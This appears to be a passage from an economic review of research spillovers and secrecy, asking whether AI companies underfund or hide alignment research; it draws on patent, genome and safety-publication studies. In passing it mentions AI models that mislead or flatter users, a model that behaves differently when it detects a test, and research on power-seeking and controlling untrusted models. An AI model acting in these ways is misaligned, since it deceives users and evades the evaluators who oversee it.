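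Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to sharing crash data is a lack of incentive, more than practical difficulty. Tools for sharing the data already exist. Companies must report crashes to regulators in the United States and Europe, but they often give only general details, such as the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt, and rarely volunteer more. The datasets they publish mostly cover everyday driving.

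As in Tsoy's model, firms that win customers through safety have reason both to pay for safety research and to keep the results secret. If all self-driving cars are equally prone to one kind of crash, a company that runs a fifth of them and keeps its fix secret prevents only a fifth of those crashes, a secrecy loss of 80 percent.

How far this applies to alignment depends on how visible the failures are. Car crashes happen in public, the manufacturer is easy to identify, and passengers can switch to another. An AI model that misleads its users in small ways every day is fairly similar, and its developer might well treat a fix as a trade secret. A method for preventing the rare disasters that Trout describes is less likely to be an asset, because customers cannot see its effect.

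Interviews are a good way to find out why companies keep secrets, since secrecy leaves few records to count. They also turn up motives that theory leaves out, such as internal politics. They are much worse for measuring how large an effect is. Twelve people cannot tell us how common an attitude is across an industry, and people who work with the data do not necessarily decide whether to release it. Interviewees may also find it easier to talk about competition than about fear of lawsuits.

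The interviewees know what their companies believe the data are worth, but not what a rival would do with them. If every company already holds similar records of similar crashes, each may be guarding data that would help the others very little. An employee at one company cannot tell whether this is so, because the other companies' records are also secret.

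## Measured spillovers between firms

Economists usually estimate how much rivals gain from a firm's research by looking at the rivals' results. If one firm spends more on research and similar firms then produce more with the same workers and machines, they have probably learned something from it. The size of their gain is an estimate of the spillover.

Estimates of spillovers can be wrong because a firm's research also takes customers from its rivals, so the total effect on them combines the benefit of what they learn with the loss of sales. Similar firms may also prosper together for reasons unrelated to each other's research. *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) addressed both problems using data on 705 publicly traded American companies from the early 1980s to 2001.

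### Closeness in technology and in products

Bloom and colleagues measured two kinds of closeness between firms. Two firms are close in technology if they patent the same kinds of invention, and close in product markets if they sell the same kinds of product. A maker of medical scanners and a maker of cameras may both work on image processing without sharing a customer, so each can learn from the other's research without losing sales to it. Two firms that sell the same product but make it with different technologies can learn little from each other's research and could lose many sales to it.

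Suppose half of firm A's patents are in image processing and half in data storage, while half of firm B's are in image processing and half in engines. Multiplying their shares in each class and adding the results gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation for two firms that both have A's mix of patents gives 0.5, and dividing 0.25 by 0.5 gives A and B a closeness of 0.5. Firms with identical mixes score 1, and firms with no class in common score 0.

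Each firm has a pool of outside research it can learn from, calculated by multiplying every other firm's accumulated research spending by its closeness in technology and adding up the results. If firm B has accumulated $2 billion and its closeness to firm A is 0.5, it adds $1 billion to A's pool. A second pool measures the research of A's competitors in the same way, but bases closeness on how each firm's sales are divided among industries.

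Bloom and colleagues estimated how a firm's market value, patents, productivity and research spending changed as the two pools grew, controlling for the firm's own research and for year-by-year changes that affected all firms. A 10 percent rise in the technology pool went with a rise of almost 2 percent in sales from the same labour and capital. A 10 percent rise in competitors' research went with a fall of almost 1 percent in market value but had no clear effect on productivity, as one would expect if competitors take a firm's customers without making it less efficient.

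The method works only if many firms have similar technology but different customers, or the same customers but different technology. The leading AI developers build similar models and sell them to the same customers, so a study of those companies alone could hardly separate what they learn from each other from the business they take from each other.

### The tax-credit test

If demand for mobile phones surges, firms that make phone parts run their factories at full capacity, which raises their measured productivity, and have more money for research. In the data, they would seem to be learning from each other, even though they are all responding to the same surge in demand.

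Bloom and colleagues used tax credits to find changes in some firms' research spending that would not directly affect other firms' productivity. American federal and state governments reduce a firm's tax bill according to how much research it does, and the rules change over time and differ between states. If a state raises its credit, firms with laboratories there have a reason to do more research even if demand for their products hasn't changed. If technologically similar firms elsewhere then become more productive, the likelier explanation is that they learned from that research. The test uses only the part of other firms' research that tax rules predict. It is weaker if states raise their credits when local industries are already growing.

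Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. The tax test cut the estimated effect of the technology pool on market value by two thirds. They suggest that the simple estimate is too high because good news for a whole sector both raises its firms' share prices and leads them to do more research. The effect on productivity remained under the test and was slightly larger.

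Investors' enthusiasm for AI has raised share prices and research budgets together, so a study that uses share prices to measure spillovers could overstate how much AI firms learn from one another.

### Private and social returns

| | Bloom and colleagues | Lucking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 705 | 1,985 |
| Last year of data | 2001 | 2015 |
| Private return | 20.7% | 13.6% |
| Social return | 55.0% | 57.7% |

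These are returns on a little extra research, so a social return of 57.7 percent means that adding $100 to accumulated research raises the economy's output by $57.70 a year.

Lucking and colleagues calculated the returns from three estimates. A 1 percent rise in a firm's own research stock raises its output by 0.015 percent. A 1 percent rise in the technology pool raises it by 0.231 percent. A 1 percent rise in competitors' research lowers the firm's market value by 0.086 percent, and they assume that half of this comes from lost output and the rest from lower prices. The median firm has output of $2.345 for every dollar of accumulated research, so

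social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6 percent

If all firms are alike, the amount competitors lose to a firm's research equals the amount the firm gains from them. This amount counts toward the firm's private return but cancels out of the social return. Of the $13.60 a year that a firm earns from another $100 of research, $10.10 is therefore business stealing and only $3.50 is extra output of its own. Other firms' learning adds $54.20 a year to the social return.

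These figures depend on assumptions. If all of the fall in market value came from lost output, the private return would be 24 percent instead of 14. With the estimates from the tax test, the same formula gives a social return of about 70 percent. The technology pool had a smaller effect on productivity outside manufacturing, which would lower the social return there to about 38 percent if nothing else changed. The social return is more than twice the private return in all these cases.

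On one measure, the social return to research was stable, at 64 percent in 1985 and 61 percent in 2015. The main exception was the digital boom of 1995 to 2004, when the effect of outside research on share prices was 48 percent larger than in the late 1980s and the effect of competitors' research was 38 percent smaller. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to market exuberance about firms that did a lot of research.

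Their results also offer some evidence of racing. When competitors do 10 percent more research, a firm raises its own research, as a share of sales, by about half a percent. (The paper's text gives a figure ten times as large, which does not match its coefficient.) The link was absent before 1995 and grew stronger afterwards. This response is mild compared with the races in Gan's models, but it comes from industries where nobody expected one winner to take most of the market.

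Other methods give much larger returns to research. Innovation Growth Lab's review *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) describes a calculation by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers in which each dollar spent on research returns about $13.30 in benefits. They compared actual economic growth with a scenario in which all innovation stops and incomes stay flat. Their result is an average over all research, including the most valuable, so it is a poor guide to what one more dollar would achieve.

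### The same argument applies to capabilities research

Capabilities research is ordinary commercial research, and if it resembles the research in these studies, it has large spillovers. Trout's argument that rivals' copying discourages exploratory safety research would then apply to much capabilities research too, so it would not be enough to show that companies neglect alignment in favour of capabilities.

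A 2017 version of *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, by Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2013), explains why shifting a little of a company's research budget between areas matters to society only if the benefits to others differ between those areas. A company that wants to maximise profit divides its budget so that the last dollar in each area earns the same private return, because if one area earned more, the company would move money there. A small shift therefore costs the company almost nothing.

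Suppose an AI company earns $14 a year from the last $100 it spends on either capabilities or alignment research, and the capabilities research brings others another $44 a year, as in Lucking and colleagues' estimates. Moving $100 from capabilities to alignment then helps society only if the alignment research brings others more than $44 a year. If the capabilities research also causes expected harm worth $20 a year, the threshold falls to $24. The estimates in these studies count only output, so they leave out such harm.

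These estimates also don't measure the loss from secrecy. The spillovers occurred despite whatever secrecy the firms practised, so nobody can tell from them how much more the knowledge would have been worth if all of it had spread. The firms in both studies also held patents, which patent offices publish when they grant them, except for the few inventions kept hidden by government secrecy orders. A company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets may reveal less of what it knows.

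Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research had lower social returns because those firms work more in technological niches, where few others can use what they learn. Alignment research could have the same problem. A method for reading a model's internal workings is of little immediate use to a developer whose staff don't understand such methods, so its measured spillover may be small even if it would greatly benefit everyone once rivals could use it.

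### When rivals use a firm's science

A firm may do less research if it knows that rivals will use its findings. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, looked for this effect in 800,000 scientific publications by companies between 1980 and 2015. Patents often cite scientific papers, so they could see whether a company's science was used in its own inventions or in those of its rivals.

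"Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research" found that firms produce more research when they use it themselves and less when rivals use it. For example, suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $15 million to the firm's own products. The firm will go ahead if publication lets rivals take $3 million of business from it, but not if they can take $8 million.

Arora and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that companies' patents increasingly cited corporate science over those years, and that citations by rivals rose faster than citations by the firm that did the work. They suggest this may be related to the decline of research relative to development in corporate budgets. The two trends are consistent with that link, but other changes over the 35 years could have contributed to the decline. According to the American Economic Association's *The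 risk of research*, American businesses spent $337 billion on research and development in 2018, only a fifth of it on research. Patents seldom protect research, and companies often publish it.

Firms still do some open research, partly because it helps them understand and use what universities discover. But Arora and colleagues found that spillovers can discourage the research that produces them, as Arrow expected.

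The result is limited by its use of publications to measure research, since a firm that stops publishing may still be doing the work. If a company becomes more secretive because rivals use its papers, it might look in these data much like a company that has cut its research. The consequences would differ, because the secretive company would still have the knowledge, though only it could use it, while in the other case nobody would have it.

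Whether the result carries over to alignment depends on what rivals gain. A rival that adopts a method for making chatbots more reliable becomes a stronger competitor, so the deterrent that Arora and colleagues found should apply. If a method only prevents rare disasters, a rival that adopts it wins few customers and becomes less dangerous to the company that developed it, so the deterrent would be weak or even reversed. But the other half of their finding is discouraging here, because such a method adds little to that company's own products.

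### Clean and dirty technology

Much of the benefit of alignment research, like that of clean technology research, goes to people who never buy the product. A wind turbine can supply the same electricity as a coal plant without making its neighbours ill. Economists have measured the spillovers from both clean and polluting technologies.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared clean and dirty patents in energy production, cars, fuel and lighting. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so citations partly record who learned from whom. On average, clean patents received 43 percent more citations than dirty ones. The patents that cited clean ones were also more prominent.

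Counting only direct citations undervalues a patent that inspired one very influential successor. In a later version of the study, which covered energy production and transportation, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore included the whole chain of later patents and allowed for many other differences between the two groups. The gap was again 43 percent.

They gave two reasons for the gap. Clean technologies have more general applications and are radically new, whereas dirty innovation mostly refines what already exists. On these results, moving research money from dirty to clean technology would produce more knowledge that other firms can use, as well as cleaner air.

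Alignment research should not be expected to have the same advantage, because capabilities research is also new and has general applications. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that clean technology has spillovers about as large as those of information technology, the field to which AI capabilities research belongs. To show a similar gap, alignment research would have to outperform a field with much larger spillovers than incremental work on engines. Some of it might, such as a general way to check what a neural network has learned. A fix for one model's tendency to flatter its users probably would not.

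Citations are also an incomplete measure of spillovers. Innovation Growth Lab's review describes a study by Myers and Lanahan of research grants that the US Department of Energy gave to small businesses. Myers and Lanahan compared the text of the funding announcements with the topics of later patents, which let them count related inventions without relying on citations. To separate the effect of the money from the quality of the firms, they used state programmes that added to some firms' grants for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For every patent that a grant recipient produced, others produced three more. Citations alone would have missed about half of these spillovers.

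Many of the extra inventions were in fields quite different from the one the government had targeted, the pattern Nelson described for basic research. They were also concentrated in the regions that were cheapest to reach from the recipient. If the same is true of AI, companies in the same city may learn from each other much sooner than developers abroad learn from them, even if none of them publishes.

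Missed citations would not matter for the comparison of clean and dirty technology if they were equally common in both, but nobody can check that from citations alone. A citation also shows only that one invention is connected to another, not how much the connection was worth.

### Two market failures at once

The extra citations that clean patents receive reflect only the spread of knowledge. Clean technology also avoids harm, and Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2005) argue in *A tale of two market failures* that markets can fail to pay for either the knowledge or the avoided harm.

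Suppose a new filter would cost $40 million to develop and would prevent $100 million of damage to the health of people living near factories. Without a law against pollution, the factories gain nothing from the filter and do not buy it, so nobody develops it. This first failure occurs because the people who benefit from the filter are not the customers.

If the government taxed the pollution at the value of the damage it does, factories would pay up to $100 million for the filter. But other firms would copy the design and drive down the price, so the inventor would earn only $30 million and still lose money. This is the second failure, the one Arrow described.

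Without the tax, a research grant for half the cost would not be enough, since the inventor would still have to find $20 million and would have no customers. Even a grant for the full cost would produce only a filter that no factory installs. With both the tax and the half grant, the inventor spends $20 million and earns $30 million, and society gets $100 million of benefit for a total cost of $40 million.

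Jaffe and colleagues therefore favour combining policies that reduce emissions directly with policies that support the development and adoption of clean technology. An article in Grist states the rule that two market failures need two policy instruments, and adds that studies have repeatedly found a carbon price plus research support more cost-effective than either alone. Jaffe and colleagues are cautious about the details and recommend trying different policies and evaluating them systematically.

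Adoption spillovers occur when one firm's use of a new technology gives other firms information about it. A factory that installs an unfamiliar filter shows its neighbours whether the filter works, and they pay nothing for the information. Similarly, the first AI developer to use a new alignment method in a leading model risks making the model worse, while other developers can wait to see the result.

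Alignment methods that prevent rare disasters suffer from both failures. In the filter example, an inventor who keeps the filter secret loses no sales while factories pay nothing for pollution. Once factories have to pay, secrecy means losing sales, because every factory is a potential customer. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps an alignment method secret loses no sales as long as its rivals do not pay for the danger they create. A pollution tax, or another rule that creates demand, therefore rewards new research and also gives the owner of an existing method a reason to sell it.

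### Where the parallel with pollution fails

Setting a pollution tax requires measuring the pollution and the harm it does. Inspectors can measure what leaves a chimney, and doctors can compare the health of people who live near it and far from it. Nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI system, so there is no record of damage to base a tax on. If one expert thinks a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe and another thinks 1 in 100,000, the first expert's estimate implies a tax 100 times as high as the second's.

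Climate change is a partial counterexample, because its worst effects also lie in the future and economists disagree about their cost. But governments can still measure carbon dioxide and set a price per tonne, even if that price is disputed. AI has no equivalent unit, and the nearest substitute is computing power. The chip tax that Jones raised as a possibility could pay for alignment research, but it would not encourage developers to use the results. A developer that adopts an alignment method still needs about as many chips, so it would owe about as much tax, whereas a factory that installs a filter pays less pollution tax immediately.

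Regulators would also find it harder to confirm that the remedy works. They can test a filter under its operating conditions, but not a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

Clean and dirty technologies are mostly rivals, since each new wind farm reduces a country's need for coal power. Alignment and capabilities research more often support each other, because an alignment method that makes a model sell better can also increase demand for computing power and speed up capabilities research. Such a method is more like a filter on a coal plant, which lets the plant keep operating. Moving money from dirty to clean technology directly reduces pollution from dirty technology, but moving money from capabilities to alignment may reduce the danger by less than this comparison suggests.

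Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could sort patents because a patent on wind power is recognisably clean. AI research is also harder to sort, because many findings belong to both alignment and capabilities, and patent data would miss much of it because it appears in papers or stays inside companies. A comparable study of AI could match alignment and capabilities papers from the same year and count how often other laboratories build on each. It would have to adjust for the much larger number of capabilities researchers, because a paper in a larger field has more people who might cite it. It would also miss methods that rivals adopt without publishing anything, which may be the most important spillover for alignment.

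## Natural experiments with secrecy and disclosure

Spillover estimates tell us little about the economic cost of secrecy. Comparing secret inventions with published ones doesn't help much either, because firms choose what to hide and may hide their best ideas. Economists have therefore looked for outside events that made some knowledge more secret or more open but didn't change access to similar knowledge.

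The studies below concern patents, laboratory mice and genes. They support the claim about alignment only if they show that secrecy does more damage to knowledge that mostly benefits the public than to knowledge that earns its owner money. Basic research is the closest match to alignment research in these studies, because much of its benefit also goes to people who don't pay for it.

### Inventions that the patent office ordered secret

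In July 1940, as the United States prepared for war, Congress allowed the patent office to order an invention kept secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. While the order lasted, the inventor got no patent, could not disclose the invention without permission and had no right of appeal. Breaking the order could mean two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on inventions that included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled almost all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

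The inventions placed under secrecy orders were unusually important. Their patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year, so a simple comparison would make secrecy look helpful. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used the fact that most of the orders ended together in 1945. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. For each year, Gross compared the secret patents with others in the same technology class, then checked how the gap changed between 1940 and 1945. If long secrecy discourages later inventors from building on an invention, the secret patents from 1940 should do worse relative to their contemporaries than those from 1945.

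Among applicants who had no wartime research contract with the government, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to receive at least one later citation, relative to their contemporaries. About 86 percent of all patents in this group received one. Patents that reviewers considered for secrecy but did not restrict showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself caused it.

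The citation record starts only in 1947, and patent examiners probably added most of the citations, so a citation is evidence that two inventions were closely related, not that one inventor had read the other's patent. Gross therefore also tracked words that first appeared in the title of a wartime patent. New words from patents that stayed secret longer appeared in fewer later titles, which is consistent with the citation results.

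Government contractors' patents showed no detectable loss. Contractors could ask for permission to disclose a secret invention, especially to military suppliers, so limited sharing among trusted parties may have prevented much of the damage. But contractors also had other advantages, including a government customer, and the study cannot separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of sharing.

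Secrecy mostly delayed follow-on invention. Patents that stayed secret for longer received fewer citations from inventions made three or four years later, but the difference faded after that. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, since later inventors eventually picked up the ideas. Such a delay would matter much more for an alignment method if it fell in the most dangerous period.

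Secrecy also kept products off the market. Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, received more secrecy orders than any other company. Gross searched five editions of its sales catalogue for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Customers may have lost less than this suggests, because other companies may have sold substitutes.

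Some firms stopped patenting in the affected fields altogether. From 1946 to 1950, a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than one with hardly any secret applications, allowing for their pre-war records. The difference was 67 points for small applicants, and it was still 25 points for the whole group in the late 1950s. Patent data cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. Gross thinks they reduced their research, because large firms would have reacted more strongly than small ones if they had only switched to trade secrets.

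The orders did keep the inventions secret. Before 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents appeared no more often than other new words, either in the text of other patents or in the books that Google later scanned. Their use jumped in both in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. If the inventions had been leaking, the rise should have started earlier.

The results don't show whether secrecy did more damage to basic or public-benefit knowledge than to other knowledge. Most of the technologies had both military and commercial uses, and Gross did not divide them by who benefited. The closest test excluded weapons patents, which had little commercial potential. The results barely changed, so weapons were not driving the average, but the test gives no separate estimate for them.

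Wartime secrecy was also harsher than the kind AI companies practise, because an inventor under a secrecy order often could not sell the product, while an AI company can sell a model and keep its training method secret. Part of the loss Gross measured would therefore not arise at an AI company.

### Publishing patent applications sooner

Until the end of 2000, an American patent application could stay secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish any application filed on or after 29 November 2000 within 18 months, unless the applicant gave up patent protection abroad. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu calculated in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2022) that this brought disclosure forward by about two years on average, which they revised to about a year and a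 half in the 2023 journal version.

Companies often file for the same invention in several places, and since it opened in 1977 the European Patent Office has published applications after 18 months. Hegde and colleagues therefore compared each of 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003 with the European application for the same invention. This means the quality of the invention cannot explain a difference between the two.

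After the Act, American patents received 14.7 percent more citations from other inventors in the ten years after disclosure. The time until their first few citations fell by 25 to 29 percent, but some of that drop was automatic, because the time was counted from the application date and nobody can cite a patent that isn't yet public. Most of the inventions were already public in Europe, so the study measured only the added effect of American publication. The effect was larger when the foreign version of the patent was in Japanese, which fewer American inventors could read.

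After Congress passed the Act, firms whose patent applications became public about 16 months sooner than average raised their research spending by 4 percent relative to other firms. Hegde and colleagues estimate that raising the research tax credit by 6 to 16 percentage points would have had about the same effect. These results don't support the 26 Nobel laureates who wrote to the Senate before the Act passed to warn that early publication would hurt inventors.

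Firms may have spent more partly because they could avoid duplicating each other's work. Suppose an invention would cost $10 million to finish and would be worth $15 million, but there is a one in five chance that a rival's pending application already covers it. A firm that can't see pending applications expects to earn 0.8 × 15 − 10, or $2 million. A firm that can see them spends the $10 million only if no rival's application covers the invention, and expects to earn 0.8 × (15 − 10), or $4 million. Consistent with this, very similar patents became less similar after the Act, and inventors abandoned fewer applications.

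This example depends on a rival's patent stopping the firm from using the invention. A company that publishes a patent application discloses its method but may still be able to charge others to use it, whereas an AI company that publishes a training method usually loses its lead. We can therefore infer little from the extra research spending about what AI companies would do if they had to publish.

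Early publication also helped inventors sell their ideas. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that biomedical companies licensed inventions about 10 months sooner on average after the Act. This fits Arrow's disclosure paradox, since a buyer can inspect a published application without gaining the right to use the invention.

Hegde and colleagues didn't compare basic with commercial knowledge, but they found that citations rose most in the fields where the largest share of applicants gave up foreign protection to keep their applications secret. Secrecy was presumably worth most to its owners in these fields. If owners have little commercial reason to hide alignment findings, this result suggests that opening up capabilities findings would spread more knowledge than opening up alignment findings would. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the value of secrecy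 to an owner doesn't show how much of an invention's benefit goes to the public.

### Libraries that brought patents closer

Knowledge can be public but hard to access. In 1975 anyone could read an American patent, but outside the patent office's headquarters only 20 libraries held a full working collection and the tools to search it. The patent office then began adding libraries, and by 1997 every state had at least one.

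Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared areas within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries with areas around 267 other libraries that held government documents. Before the patent libraries opened, the two groups followed similar trends. In the five years after, inventors near the new patent libraries filed about 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 people, an increase of 18 percent. Estimates using other comparison groups ranged from 8 to 20 percent. The effect was smaller and statistically uncertain 15 to 50 miles away, and there was no effect between 50 and 100 miles.

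The estimate would be too high if libraries had applied for patent collections because they expected a local boom, but that seems unlikely. Honolulu got its collection before San Francisco, and some librarians said the annual training trip to Washington was one of the attractions. When Furman and colleagues compared areas with a new collection only with areas that would get one later, they still found a 13 percent increase.

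The libraries in this study served areas with an average of about 725,000 people, so 3.2 extra patents per 100,000 people come to about 23 a year per library. In a small survey from the early 1990s, the average patent library spent about $57,000 a year on the service, including salaries. That is about $2,500 for each extra patent, not counting the inventors' own research costs.

Furman and colleagues use an antibiotic to show how this can happen. By 1980 the drug company Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better version of erythromycin and was close to giving up. Then, at the patent office, its chemists came across a patent from the Yugoslavian firm Pliva for a molecule with the properties they wanted. They filed their own patent on a modified version six months after Pliva's became public, and Pfizer later agreed a licence with Pliva. The drug, sold as Zithromax,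 eventually brought in up to $2 billion a year. The new libraries gave inventors elsewhere the same chance to come across useful patents.

The libraries increased patenting most in chemistry, where a patent shows the exact structure of a molecule. In an earlier survey, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours in chemistry but only 3 in electrical engineering. A vague paper about an alignment method might therefore do little for rival developers, even if it were free to read. More than half of the increase came from patents that used words new to the region but already familiar elsewhere. Patents with words new to the whole country did not increase, so the libraries spread existing ideas but had no detectable effect on the number of entirely new ones.

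The gain came mostly from firms' patents, and the effect on university patents was small. Universities file few patents, and their researchers publish most of what they learn in journals, which the study did not count. The small effect therefore doesn't show that open access matters less for basic knowledge. Furman and colleagues measured the gain in commercial invention but not in basic science.

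### Engineered mice and human genes

Some events changed the terms on which researchers could use knowledge that was already partly public. In the late 1990s DuPont controlled patents on the OncoMouse, which is engineered to develop cancer, and on mice engineered so that researchers could switch off a gene in a chosen part of the body. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, then reached agreements with DuPont that made it easier for academics to use both kinds of mice.

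*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared papers describing these mice with papers describing other engineered mice that the agreements did not cover. After the agreements, the DuPont mice attracted significantly more follow-on research than the others. The increase came largely from researchers who took the work in new directions, so the restrictions had reduced the variety of research as well as the amount. Furman and colleagues also mention that cheaper access to science books during the Second World War increased scientific output, particularly where libraries bought the books, and that open collections of living organisms encouraged follow-on research.

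These studies show that restrictions can slow basic research. They did not measure how the same restrictions affected companies' products, so they don't show that basic research suffers more than commercial research.

Two studies of human genes come closer, because both measured scientific and commercial results. Around 2000 a private company, Celera, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera restricted the use of its data and charged companies for it, but a gene's sequence became free to all once the public project had sequenced it too, which took up to two years. Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) compared genes that Celera had held with genes that were public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced both scientific research on the genes and products based on them, such as diagnostic tests, by roughly 20 to 30 percent.

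The effects lasted well beyond the two years, whereas the loss of citations under the wartime secrecy orders was mostly confined to a few years. Scientists may have settled on the freely available genes and kept studying them, although the study cannot prove this.

Sampat and Williams, in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?* (2019), asked whether patents on genes affected later science and products. Firms patented genes that already looked more valuable, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would mislead. Instead, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used differences in how often patent examiners approve applications, which meant that two similar genes could get different results by chance. They found no important effect with either method.

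Both results can be right, because Celera's restrictions differed from a patent. A patented sequence is public, and academics often use patented genes without asking, whereas Celera controlled who could see and use its data, and on what terms. If this difference explains the results, restricted access did more harm than legal ownership, which would make Celera the closer parallel to a developer that keeps its findings in-house. The two studies also covered different genes and used different methods, so this is only one possible explanation.

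Williams found losses of similar size in scientific research and product development, and Sampat and Williams found little loss in either. Neither result supports the idea that secrecy hurts public-benefit work more than commercial work. But both studies compared scientific and commercial uses of one kind of finding, gene sequences, while the claim about alignment concerns which kind of finding a developer hides.

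### What a fair test would need

A direct test would take one event that hid or revealed both kinds of finding and compare the losses. The data may already exist, because the 1999 Act applied to patents in every field. A researcher could sort American patents into inventions that mainly protect people, such as brakes and smoke alarms, and inventions that mainly improve performance, such as engines. If early publication raised citations much more for the first group, that would give the claim some support. None of the studies above sorted patents this way.

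Citations count only later inventions, so even that comparison would miss rivals who use a method without inventing anything further. The loss from secrecy depends on how much of a finding's value comes from other people using it and how much secrecy reduces that use. Natural experiments measure something close to the reduction in use.

Suppose secrecy reduces the value of other developers' use of any finding by a quarter. A capabilities finding worth 100 might get 60 of its value from its owner's sales and 40 from other developers' use, so society loses 10. An alignment finding worth 100 might get 20 from its owner's use and 80 from other developers' use, so society loses 20. The same proportional reduction causes twice the loss for alignment. If secrecy instead halved the value of other developers' use for the capabilities finding alone, the two losses would be equal.

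Secrecy delayed wartime inventions, slowed the spread of patented ideas and held back work on Celera's genes, but an average effect, however large, doesn't show that hiding an alignment finding wastes more than hiding a capabilities finding. A natural experiment that found equal effects for both kinds of finding would not refute that claim either.

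## What AI companies publish, and how fast rivals catch up

The wartime secrecy orders left a record of which inventions the government hid and when it released them, but AI companies leave no such record. Outsiders can instead count the papers the companies publish, ask staff about unpublished work, and measure how long rivals take to match a new model.

### Counts of published safety research

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams counted papers on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and an online preprint archive, for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper from the archive only if its first author listed an affiliation with one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and put each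 in the category that fitted it best.

| Topic | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's reasoning from its internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent bad behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
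| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and inhibit attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe by construction | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of deception to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Manage risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
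| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues knew they were missing unpublished work, so they also considered how research on each topic could improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation and make its products more useful. They concluded that research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities helped.

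The number of papers a company publishes depends on both how much research it does and how much of that research it releases. Suppose the three companies publish one in five of their projects on human feedback, which can improve a product, and four in five of their interpretability projects. Their 31 papers on feedback would then come from 155 projects, and their 19 on interpretability from about 24. They would be doing more than six times as much work on feedback while publishing only 1.6 times as many papers about it. Release rates probably do differ by topic. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability was relatively unproblematic to publish, but that some work on robustness could teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard.

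A later, broader count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With a language model's help, the team classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. Adjusted for each institution's share of the authors, this research made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 80 papers to measure growth, because the later count added Meta and Microsoft, covered a period that began two years earlier and included research on products already in use.

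Companies' papers on generative AI received an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. That could mean company research is more useful to others, in which case each unpublished finding is a larger loss. But a company that publishes only its best work will also have a high average. The data are also incomplete. Strauss and colleagues noticed that they lacked the full version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The dataset recorded 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's papers.

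The companies choose topics that roughly fit their commercial interests. As a share of their output, they published about twice as much as the universities on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, and about a third as much on misinformation. These comparisons are based on keyword searches that found only 24 company papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation.

Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be publishing less on purpose, and that its move from pure research towards the Gemini product probably contributed.

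The wider field shows no such decline. *Brainrot* (2026) counted more than 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. Safety papers' share of all papers rose from about 9 to 12 percent. Most AI researchers work outside the few leading companies, so these totals could rise even if every leading company published less.

OpenAI's publications give a similarly incomplete picture. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted certain words in 424 web articles and 180 publications that OpenAI released between 2015 and 2025. "Safety" and "risk" dominate both collections, and "alignment" became prominent in the publications more recently. These counts show which topics OpenAI discussed, but an article can mention safety many times without containing anything a rival could use.

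### What the companies allow their staff to publish

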